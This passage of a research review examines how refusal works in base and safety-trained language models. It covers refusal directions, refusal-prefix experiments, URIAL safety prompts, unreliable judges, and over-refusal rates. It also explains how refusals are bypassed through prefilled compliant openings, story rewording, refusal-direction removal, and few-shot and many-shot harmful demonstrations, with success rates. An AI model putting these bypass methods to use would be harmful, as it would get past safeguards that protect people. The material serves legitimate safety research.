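Older models make it possible to check how much refusal remains without this route. Pythia 12B was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that predates ChatGPT. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. It refused 100% when the context began with Vicuna's standard description of a curious user talking to an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Many of these were incompetent refusals, so the figure doesn't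 show that Pythia had become a careful assistant. But the description raised the refusal rate without mentioning safety or telling the assistant to refuse anything.

Pythia and LLaMA 1 show that ordinary text can teach a model to refuse, but not that it accounts for the much higher refusal rates of some newer models. Qwen3.5-9B's base model refuses almost as often as its chat version, and synthetic dialogues or instruction data in its training data are a plausible reason. No published experiment has compared refusals on these tests between two models that differ only in whether they were trained on such data, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

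### How much safety training adds

Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions of a base model and its chat version differ, which suggests that safety training does more than strengthen a mechanism from pretraining. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the two directions had a very low cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Removing the chat model's own direction reduced its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction reduced them only to 95%. Tests on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models that Kissane and colleagues had studied, led to the same conclusion.

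Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the process in more detail in OLMo 3, for which Ai2 has released checkpoints from throughout training. The similarity between the base model's direction and the final refusal direction was 0.155, above the roughly 0.07 that a comparable random direction might reach but far from a match. The base direction stabilized in the later part of pretraining without moving closer to the final one. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it without rebuilding it. Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods on three model families and found that every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's.

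These results conflict less with those of Kissane and colleagues, who put chat-model directions into base models, than they seem to. Du and colleagues mainly did the reverse. A base model can respond to the chat model's direction even if the chat model no longer relies on the base model's direction.

Researchers compute the direction by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, not refusals with answers, which may also explain some of the difference. The two comparisons are nearly the same in a chat model that refuses almost everything harmful, but in a base model that refuses a fifth of the time, the direction may mostly represent that a request is about something harmful and be less closely linked to refusing. If so, pretraining gives the model the ability to recognize harmful requests and a weak tendency to refuse them, and safety training makes it refuse the requests it recognizes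 as harmful much more reliably.

Refusal does have some basis of its own in the base model. Yu and colleagues searched three base models for a small set of internal units that could produce refusals by themselves and without which the model would comply. They left the weights unchanged and learned a mask that switched units on or off. The selected units made up less than 1% of each model. When tested on harmful requests that the search had not used, these units alone refused all of them, and the base models without these units refused none.

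The perfect refusal rate is limited evidence, because a fragment of the model that refused every request, harmful or not, would also achieve it. Switching the units off in the full model is a better test. On another collection, this raised the share of harmful answers from 48% to 91% for Llama-3-8B, from 33% to 89% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 42% to 88% for Mistral-7B. Switching off the same number of random units had a much smaller effect. But the search had rewarded compliance in the remaining units, so part of the increase may come from incoherent answers becoming usable. The sets of units found by separate searches on the same model overlapped by only 26%, which suggests that a base model has many partial mechanisms for refusing rather than one.

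### The first words of the answer

Chat models begin their refusals in very few ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Even the first token helps distinguish refusals from other answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was asked about hazardous knowledge, it opened most of its refusals with "I" and almost none of its other answers.

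Qi and colleagues then started a base model's answer the same way, with a *refusal prefix* (the opening words of a refusal), and let the model continue. GPT-4 rated each output for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only those rated 5 as harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
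| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Without any prefix, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. With the best prefix, the base models scored about as well as models with full safety training. No weights changed, and the context contained no rules or examples.

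Longer and more specific openings worked better, as expected of a text predictor. "I apologize" can lead into an apology for a late reply followed by a full answer, while "I apologize, but I cannot" leaves few continuations other than declining. Qi and colleagues note that following a refusal prefix with a refusal is a natural pattern in language, which a model should already have learned in pretraining.

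The experiment has two limits. A base model that wrote "I cannot" and then rambled would have scored as well as one that gave a sensible refusal. The researchers also added the prefix to every request. It would presumably have made the models refuse harmless requests too, so it produces refusals without helping the models decide when to refuse.

### Where chat models and base models differ

The prefix result suggests that safety training could succeed by changing only how answers begin. Qi and colleagues checked whether it had done so by comparing the two models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. They took the 330 requests, generated harmful answers with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and computed the divergence for each token position $k$:

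$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base models was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the chat model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the base model did.

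Qi and colleagues explain this by what the training rewards. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the product to nearly zero by making the first token, $h_1$, very unlikely, without changing the second factor. Ordinary training data does little to change that factor. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't start a harmful answer and then stop to refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored only on answers it generates itself. Once it opens every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it doesn't learn to stop there.

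Uniform openings may also explain why a single direction controls so much of a chat model's refusals. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) derived how training on the first word of a refusal changes the model's final-layer activations. Each example pushes the activation towards the vector for its opening token, so if every refusal in the training data opens with the same token, the examples push in largely the same direction. The variety of openings can be measured as $1/\max_k f_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. This equals 1 if all refusals start alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on OLMo 2 1B, refusals with more varied openings were harder to remove by subtracting one direction. The evidence comes from a single small model, but it suggests that the refusal direction is partly a by-product of repetitive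 training examples.

### How a safety demonstration works

When a harmful request follows a safety demonstration in the same format, a base model is more likely to start its answer with a refusal, as the demonstration does. It then completes the refusal using patterns learned in pretraining. The demonstration doesn't need a rule about explosives or fraud, because the model can already identify such requests as harmful.

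Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words themselves, so their experiment supports only the second half of this account. Earlier research cited by Du and colleagues provides some evidence for the first half. It found that safety prompts typically shift the internal representation of a request in the refusal direction. A prompt can apparently produce some of the effect that researchers get by adding the vector directly.

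The figures for Llama-2-7B give a rough idea of what a demonstration has to achieve. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer opens with "I cannot fulfill", and suppose that other answers are harmful as often as they were with no prefix. The overall rate of harmful answers is then

$$q \times 5.4\% + (1-q) \times 68.6\%.$$

This comes to 37% if $q$ is 0.5, about 12% if it is 0.9, and 6% if it is 0.99. The calculation slightly understates the danger of the other answers, because some answers without a prefix were already refusals. The result still depends heavily on one early choice. A few words of context can raise $q$ substantially and make a base model look safe on a test.

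The same dependence makes refusal easy to lose. If a model opens with a refusal with probability $q = 0.9$, someone who draws ten independent answers has about a 65% chance of getting at least one that doesn't. Prefilling a compliant opening bypasses this step. Safety-trained models share this weakness, and further training can also remove their tendency to refuse. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusal opening from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07 across five models. But a safety-trained model's high initial probability is stored in its weights, while much of a prompted base model's may come from text in the context, and other text in the same context can lower it.

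## Safety scores of prompted models on fixed tests

A safety prompt that works mainly by making answers likely to begin with a refusal should do well on a test of plain harmful requests. In 2023, Lin and colleagues ran such a test with URIAL, their prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and some base models scored almost as high for safety as models trained with RLHF. Later studies identified which parts of the prompt matter and found that the scores can change a great deal with the wording of the examples or the choice of judge.

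### URIAL and its safety test

Lin and colleagues designed URIAL after comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version one token at a time. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions and checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the exceptions were stylistic, such as greetings and transitions, but they also included words typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". If training mostly changes words like these, a prompt that demonstrates the right style might have much of the same effect.

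The prompt begins with general instructions adapted from those Meta suggests for Llama-2-chat. They describe a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, forbid harmful or illegal content even where it would be useful, and allow the assistant to decline controversial topics. The same three questions and answers then follow for every user. One is the safety demonstration about the friend who stole money, another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the last is about renewable energy. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited the question, and a short closing paragraph.

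They tested the prompt on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 questions that they assembled from existing collections. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests and 200 test safety. Half of the safety questions come from attacks that crowdworkers wrote for Ganguli and colleagues, and half come from MaliciousInstruct, a collection of harmful instructions. The model answers each question once, always using the most likely next token. ChatGPT then rates the answer for safety from 1 to 5, where 1 means the answer promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions, 3 means it is neither safe nor unsafe, and 5 means it does not go along with the malicious request at all.

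| What the model had | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question and answer labels only | 1.57 | – | 1.50 |
| Base model, ordinary examples | 1.97 | – | – |
| Base model, examples chosen to resemble the question | 2.17 | – | – |
| Base model, URIAL with one example | – | – | 4.88 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | 5.00 | – |
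| Safety-trained version | 5.00 (RLHF) | 4.75 (supervised fine-tuning) | 5.00 (RLHF) |

A dash marks a combination for which Lin and colleagues gave no score.

Prompting alone raised Llama-2-7B from near the bottom of the scale to within 0.03 points of its RLHF version. Mistral-7B scored higher with a prompt than it did after supervised fine-tuning, and higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 4.74.

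An average can hide a few very bad answers. If a share $f$ of the answers gets a 1, the average $\bar{s}$ can be at most $5 - 4f$, so

$$f \le \frac{5-\bar{s}}{4}.$$

Llama-2-7B scored 4.29 with three examples in its prompt, so as many as 35 of its 200 answers could have received the worst rating. With eight examples it scored 4.97, so at most one could have. The eight-example prompt added a second safety demonstration and examples of mathematics, coding, poetry and step-by-step instructions.

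These results look very different from those of Anthropic's red-team experiment, in which a prompt with fourteen conversations was no better than a prompt with one, even though half of URIAL's safety questions come from that experiment. Several differences could explain this, and no experiment has separated them. URIAL's prompt includes an explicit instruction to avoid harm and an example of a refusal, while the HHH prompt contained no refusals. Llama-2 and Mistral-7B are also newer than Anthropic's models. Finally, URIAL's test questions were fixed, whereas the crowdworkers in Anthropic's experiment adapted their attacks to the model's replies.

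### Instructions and examples

The one-example version of URIAL kept only the question about renewable energy, so Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 with no example of a refusal in its prompt. This suggests that the instructions caused most of the improvement, but the version that scored 1.50 lacked both the instructions and the example, so the comparison can't separate the effect of one from the other.

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of the prompt separately on three sizes of Llama-2, using 100 of the safety questions and GPT-4o as the judge.

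| Text before the question | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Labels and instructions | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Labels and three examples | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Labels, instructions and three examples | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

The instructions and the examples each raise the score a lot on their own. The examples have the larger effect at every model size, and the instructions work much better on the largest model than on the smallest. Adding the instructions to the examples raises the score only slightly more.

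One of those three examples is a refusal, so the table doesn't show whether the refusal matters more than the two harmless answers. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this while developing a successor to URIAL. Safety scores were higher when one of the three examples was a refusal than when none was, rising from 2.81 to 4.45 for Llama-2-7B, from 4.13 to 4.89 for Mistral-7B and from 1.79 to 2.69 for OLMo-7B.

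How much the prompt must include depends on the model. Llama-2-70B needed only a statement that it should avoid harm and one harmless answer in the style of an assistant. The 7-billion-parameter models did noticeably better when the prompt included an example of a refusal. OLMo-7B remained well below the others even with a refusal in its prompt, so a good prompt can't make up for every weakness in the base model. Its low score may be partly due to its short input limit, which forced the researchers to cut some of the example text.

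### The wording of the answers

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the questions, labels and instructions of the URIAL prompt but replaced its answers with GPT-4's answers to the same questions. GPT-4's answer about the friend who stole money was responsible. It expressed sympathy, argued against revenge and suggested talking to the friend. URIAL's answer also starts with sympathy, but it then states plainly that the assistant cannot help with the request, which GPT-4's answer never does.

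The table gives the average safety score and, in brackets, how many of the 100 answers got the worst rating.

| Answers in the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's own | 4.97 (0) | 4.95 (1) | 5.00 (0) |
| GPT-4's | 3.50 (32) | 3.84 (21) | 4.92 (0) |
| GPT-4's, with one sentence of refusal added | 3.88 (23) | 4.36 (11) | 4.93 (1) |

The change of wording lowered the 13B model's safety score by 1.11 points and the 7B model's by 1.47. Both models probably copied the pattern of the new answers, which are long and offer plenty of advice. The 13B model's answers to the safety questions roughly doubled in length, from 127 words to 252. When a request is less benign, a long and forthcoming answer can easily be harmful.

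Adding the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request" to GPT-4's answer recovered about half of the 13B model's loss and a quarter of the 7B model's. The rest may be due to the two harmless answers, which GPT-4 also wrote and which were left unchanged. The 70B model's score hardly changed with any of these edits, so the model seems to have picked up the intention behind the example as well as its form.

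Hua and colleagues found an even larger effect of wording when they tested examples one at a time. They measured how much a single example $c$ changes a base model's average score:

$$\bar\delta_c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[v(P(q,c)) - v(P(q))\big]$$

A judge scored the model's answers to a set of test questions with and without an example in its context. Twenty examples from a collection for testing refusals raised safety by 1.93 points on average. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the examples' answers in different styles. A version that declines, gives a reason and offers guidance raised safety by 2.19 points. A version with an introduction, numbered steps and a summary raised it by only 0.04, presumably because the refusal had become hard to recognize or had disappeared.

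The style of the refusal mattered less in a full prompt. Hua and colleagues combined two harmless examples with a safety example that GPT-4o had rewritten to be longer, friendlier and more structured. Llama-2-7B scored 4.17 with this set, compared with 4.45 for the set with a direct refusal.

One of the examples raised the safety score by 0.59 points even though it contained no harmful request. In it, a user asks how to opt out of a website's cookies, and the assistant says that it can't access that information, then gives general advice about browsers. An example about making coffee raised the score by 0.01 points. This difference is consistent with the evidence that base models represent "I don't know" and "I won't" in related ways.

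Lin and colleagues reported that URIAL was robust to the choice of examples, because a different set of three gave Mistral-7B almost the same safety score (4.93 instead of 4.92). But they tested only one strong base model and one alternative set. The later results suggest that the example questions can vary fairly freely as long as one of the answers contains a clear refusal, and that weaker models depend more on that refusal.

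### Refusals without the requests

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested whether a model learns which requests to refuse by seeing a request paired with a refusal in the prompt. They deleted the questions from a URIAL prompt with four examples, leaving the instructions and four answers, one of them a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored about as well with this prompt as with the complete one, on safety and on the other qualities.

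Showing the models what sort of request had led to the refusal was evidently unnecessary. They may have followed the instruction to avoid harmful content, which was still in place.

A training experiment in the same study avoids this problem, although it changes the weights and so doesn't involve prompted base models. An and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on answers without questions or instructions. When the answers included no refusals, the model later refused 24% of harmful requests, averaged over four collections. When they included 500 refusals, most of which named the harm they were meant to prevent, it refused 72%. Pairing the same refusals with their requests raised the rate only slightly, to 80%. Pairing helped the smaller Gemma-2-2B much more, raising its refusal rate from 35% to 69%. The larger model was apparently better at working out which requests a refusal applied to from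 the refusal alone.

### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

The safety score is inconsistent in how it treats a model's failure to answer. When Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2 only the question, with no labels, instructions or examples, the three sizes scored between 2.12 and 2.28 for safety. Adding labels lowered the scores to between 1.47 and 1.74, but it also made the models much better at answering ordinary questions, with helpfulness rising from 1.61 to 2.68 for the 7B model. The models scored higher for safety without labels because they were less able to answer anything.

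In another case the judge made the opposite error and scored harmless answers too low. Given URIAL's instructions without examples or special formatting, the 70B model began to write a new question instead of an answer in 161 of 200 cases. The software cut the text off at that point, which left the answer blank. Only 100 of the questions were ordinary ones, so at least 61 of the blank answers were to safety questions. The average safety score was 1.55, which is possible only if those blank answers averaged less than 2. A blank answer is harmless and should have scored at least 3 on the test's own scale.

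Studies also give different scores to nominally the same setup. Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored 4.29 with ChatGPT as the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 4.42 in Hua and colleagues' study and 4.97 in Huang and colleagues' study. With only URIAL's instructions, it scored 2.24 and 3.19 in those two studies, respectively. The two groups used different selections of the questions, and small differences in the prompt may also have contributed. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two studies therefore means very little.

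Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the five qualities other than safety, and Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.58, while its fine-tuned version averaged 4.38. When Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a newer and stricter version of GPT-4 in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, the prompted base model scored 3.56 and the fine-tuned one 3.66. The safety scores could shift in the same way, and there is less reason to trust them. Human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations for its ratings, but the weaker ChatGPT rated safety.

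Refusals are hard to identify, even for a strong model. When An and colleagues simply asked Llama-3.1-70B to sort answers into refusals and compliance, it performed badly. Some answers opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the harmful information, while others offered only harmless alternatives without explicitly refusing. The model became reliable after the researchers told it how to classify such cases and had it reason before deciding. It then correctly classified 98.33% of 120 test answers, half of which were difficult cases of this kind.

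### Over-refusal

The 200 safety questions can't measure over-refusal because all of them are harmful. The 800 ordinary questions partly check for it, since needless refusals should lower the helpfulness score.

Safety seems to trade off against helpfulness. Going from three examples to eight raised Llama-2-7B's safety from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered its helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08, and its scores for clarity, factuality, depth and engagement also fell. Huang and colleagues found that adding the instructions to labels and examples raised the 7B model's safety from 4.75 to 4.97 and lowered its helpfulness from 4.29 to 4.05. At 70B, both scores rose slightly. Larger models may be better at telling which requests the warnings apply to.

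Asking a model harmless questions that resemble harmful ones tests whether it refuses too much more directly than a helpfulness score does, since that score can also fall because answers became shorter or less accurate. An and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on XSTest, a public collection that includes such questions. When they added 200 requests paired with refusals to one training set, Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 92%, and its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 7% to 36%.

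None of these studies gives a comparable figure for a base model with a safety prompt. Lin and colleagues argue that URIAL strikes a better balance than RLHF, citing the request for a murder-mystery twist. Llama-2-70b-chat refused the request and the judge gave it 1 for helpfulness, while the base model with URIAL suggested ten twists and got 5. This is a single example, chosen by the researchers to illustrate their point. Some base models, such as Qwen3-8B, over-refuse even without a safety prompt, and a prompt that encourages refusal could well make this worse.

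### What an attacker could do differently

The safety test's results apply only to chat users, who cannot remove URIAL from the context. Someone who controls the context could remove it, and Llama-2-7B's score of 1.57 without URIAL roughly indicates how safe that model would then be.

Even for chat users, a score near 5 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A model that gives harmful answers to 1.5% of requests like those in the test has about a 5% chance of answering all 200 safely ($0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$), so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of that size. An attacker who tried 100 different requests on such a model would have a 78% chance of at least one success. The test also can't rank models that all score between 4.9 and 5, although some of them may be much easier to attack than others.

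Every test conversation ends after one answer. Lin and colleagues showed that a base model with URIAL can hold longer conversations, but the quality of its answers drops faster than a chat model's. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Huang and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B with URIAL nearly matched its chat version in the first turn (6.34 against 6.65) but fell further behind in the second (4.34 against 5.98). MT-Bench doesn't measure safety, but if a prompt's influence on answers weakens as the conversation grows, its influence on refusals may weaken too.

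The most serious omission is that nobody in the test rewords a request after a refusal. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) measured how much rewording can matter by testing 200 harmful requests on gpt-oss, a safety-trained open-weight model from OpenAI. The plain requests succeeded 1.5% of the time, but 81% succeeded on the first attempt after a second model, trained for the purpose, rewrote each one as part of a story. If every success got a 1 and every failure a 5, gpt-oss would score 4.94 on the plain requests and 1.76 on the rewritten ones. The lower score is close to that of Llama-2-7B with no safety prompt.

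Safety-trained models have now been tested this way on a large scale. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open-weight models against 56 *jailbreak* techniques, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals, using 4.6 million calls to the models. There seems to be no published equivalent for base models with URIAL or a similar prompt. Work since URIAL has mostly tried to make such models more helpful. Singla and colleagues, for example, have one language model criticize a base model's answers and another rewrite the prompt in response. Their prompts improved on URIAL for most base models, but their main results leave out safety. The best prompt from Hua and colleagues had nearly identical safety scores to URIAL on the same plain requests.

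A prompted base model would probably do worse than safety-trained models against the attacks that defeat them, though this is largely an inference. If a story can override behaviour trained into a model's weights, it should more easily override behaviour that depends on a thousand tokens of text.

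## How opposing demonstrations override safety demonstrations

A safety prompt contains examples of an assistant behaving well. An attacker who wants to get past it can leave the request unchanged and add *adversarial demonstrations*, which are examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests.

Most tests of this attack have used safety-trained models, and it succeeded on many of them after five to a few hundred demonstrations. There is little direct evidence about base models, but one of the main theories of how examples in a context affect a model concerns models that only predict text, and it gives reasons to expect that base models are more vulnerable.

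### Inferring the source of a text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents are consistent over long stretches. A page of short biographies, for instance, keeps moving from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the end of such a page, a model has to infer from the beginning what sort of page it is. The same ability helps it continue a prompt. If the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

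In the theory, a hidden *concept* $\theta$ produces each document, and the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

The last factor is the probability of a concept given the prompt. As examples accumulate, this probability concentrates on the concept that best explains them. A prompt that strings unrelated examples together looks unlike most documents, which could lead the model to infer the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example gives enough information about the concept to outweigh the error from the unnatural format.

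Small models trained on artificial text with hidden concepts learned from examples in their context, and did better with more and longer examples. Their only training was next-token prediction, so the theory applies most directly to base models. It doesn't establish that large models trained on web pages do the same calculation.

To apply the theory to refusals, suppose that the replies in a context come from one of two sources, a careful assistant or a compliant one. Let $O_0$ be the odds of careful against compliant before any demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the odds after $n$ demonstrations $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are

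$$O_n = O_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(d_i \mid \text{careful})}{p(d_i \mid \text{compliant})}.$$

Each fraction is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable a demonstration is if the assistant is careful than if it is compliant. A refusal has a ratio above 1 and raises the odds that the assistant is careful, while a harmful answer has a ratio below 1 and lowers them.

### A worked example

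The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the careful assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests, the compliant one refuses 20%, and the odds start even. A refusal then multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.20 = 4.75$, and a compliance multiplies them by $0.05/0.80 = 1/16$. The predicted refusal rate for the next harmful request is

$$w \times 95\% + (1-w) \times 20\%, \qquad w = \frac{O_n}{1+O_n},$$

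where $w$ is the probability that the assistant is careful.

| Demonstrations in the context | Odds, careful to compliant | Predicted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 58% |
| Three refusals | 107 to 1 | 94% |
| Three refusals, then one compliance | 6.7 to 1 | 85% |
| Three refusals, then two compliances | 1 to 2.4 | 42% |
| Three refusals, then three compliances | 1 to 38 | 22% |

In this example, one compliance outweighs one refusal. A careful assistant hardly ever complies, so a single harmful answer is strong evidence that the demonstrations come from the compliant assistant, while a refusal is only moderate evidence for the careful one because the compliant assistant still refuses a fifth of the time. It takes almost two refusals to cancel one compliance. If the compliant assistant refused only 5% of requests, the two kinds of demonstration would have equal weight.

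A longer safety prompt therefore protects less than it seems to. Ten example refusals raise the odds to nearly 6 million to 1, but six examples of compliance bring them below even. Safety training can be modeled as changing the starting odds. If training had set them at 1,000 to 1, three examples of compliance would bring them below even.

The model's own harmful replies also count as demonstrations of compliance, which fits the prompted Gopher chatbot's tendency to keep being offensive once it had started.

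The calculation is too simple in several ways. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, whereas real models respond more to recent examples. The formula as used here also gives every harmful answer the same weight, but a long answer contains more evidence than a short one, and the tenth near-copy of an example adds little to the first nine. A real model can also infer something narrower than general compliance, such as an assistant that writes insults but won't explain how to commit fraud. A demonstration's influence on the reply then depends on its similarity to the request.

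### Up to twenty demonstrations

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put up to 20 adversarial demonstrations before each harmful request from AdvBench, which contains about 500. They tested four models, all safety-trained. They identified successful attacks by checking for stock refusal phrases and using a judging model, and settled disagreements by hand.

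| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

A dash means the demonstrations didn't fit into the model's input. A test with only a few demonstrations can mislead. GPT-4 looked immune with five demonstrations but failed almost half the time with ten.

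For Vicuna, the first demonstration multiplied the odds of success by about nine, the next four by about 1.8 each, and the five after that by about 1.5 each. These estimates are rough because the first depends on a figure rounded to 1%, and a success rate over many requests isn't quite the same as the odds in the theory. Even so, real demonstrations evidently have diminishing returns, and most multiply the odds by far less than the factor of 16 in the worked example.

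Wei and colleagues also analyzed the attack mathematically, treating a model as a mixture of a harmful source with weight $\lambda$ and a safe source with weight $1-\lambda$. They showed that the expected harm comes within $\epsilon$ of the harmful source's level after

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

harmful demonstrations, where $\Delta$ is the least evidence that one demonstration provides, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small, but only its logarithm enters the formula. A model with a $\lambda$ a thousand times smaller needs just $6.9/\Delta$ more demonstrations. The proof assumes that earlier demonstrations don't change how either source would answer, so it leaves out the diminishing returns visible in Vicuna's results.

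Demonstrations of refusal can defend a model in the same way. Wei and colleagues tested one or two of them against other kinds of attack. They optimized a meaningless suffix on other models, and two refusals reduced its success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 4%. When a second language model kept rewriting the request, the same two refusals reduced the attack's success rate only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna, but from 26% to 2% on Llama-2-chat.

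In their most relevant test for a safety prompt, the context contained both refusals and harmful demonstrations, with the refusals first, as they would be if a developer had written them. Against one harmful demonstration, two refusals reduced Vicuna's failure rate from 8% to 1%. Against ten, one refusal reduced it from 87% to 59%, which divided the attacker's odds of success by almost five, but adding a second refusal reduced it only to 56%.

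### Hundreds of demonstrations

Models that accept longer inputs can be given many more demonstrations. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used up to 256 on Claude 2.0, a safety-trained Anthropic model. Five demonstrations had no effect on the tasks tested, which included violent and deceitful requests, while 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits.

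To measure changes too small to show up in success rates, Anil and colleagues calculated the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers. With $n$ demonstrations, it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value means the harmful answer is more probable. $C$ sets the starting point, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the model adapts to the examples, and $K$ is a floor. If $K$ is zero, the results form a straight line on a log-log plot, and its slope gives $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.2, each doubling of the number of demonstrations lowers the value by about 13%. The measure covers the wording of an answer as well as the decision to give one, so part of the drop may come from the model learning the style of the examples.

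The same kind of law described how models learned harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, from examples. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning and that removing the weakness could damage that useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally adapted to the examples faster. Tests of URIAL showed that larger base models also follow safety prompts more closely, and the same skill probably makes the attacker's examples more effective.

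Power laws can be consistent with the idea of accumulating evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) keeps Bayes' rule, with log-odds equal to a starting value plus the evidence from the context, but models that evidence as a power of the number of examples rather than a fixed amount per example. Existing data may not be enough to tell which formula is right. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) compared several formulas on seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, and most of the differences between the formulas were not statistically significant.

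More demonstrations do not always produce more harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, harmfulness in the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct climbed sharply between 8 and 32 demonstrations and then levelled off, whereas Anil and colleagues saw no plateau on Claude 2.0 with inputs of nearly 70,000 tokens. In the same Llama experiments, some automatic judges proved unreliable. A model shown hundreds of harmful answers can copy text from them, and these judges count the copied text as a new harmful answer even if it is unrelated to the request.

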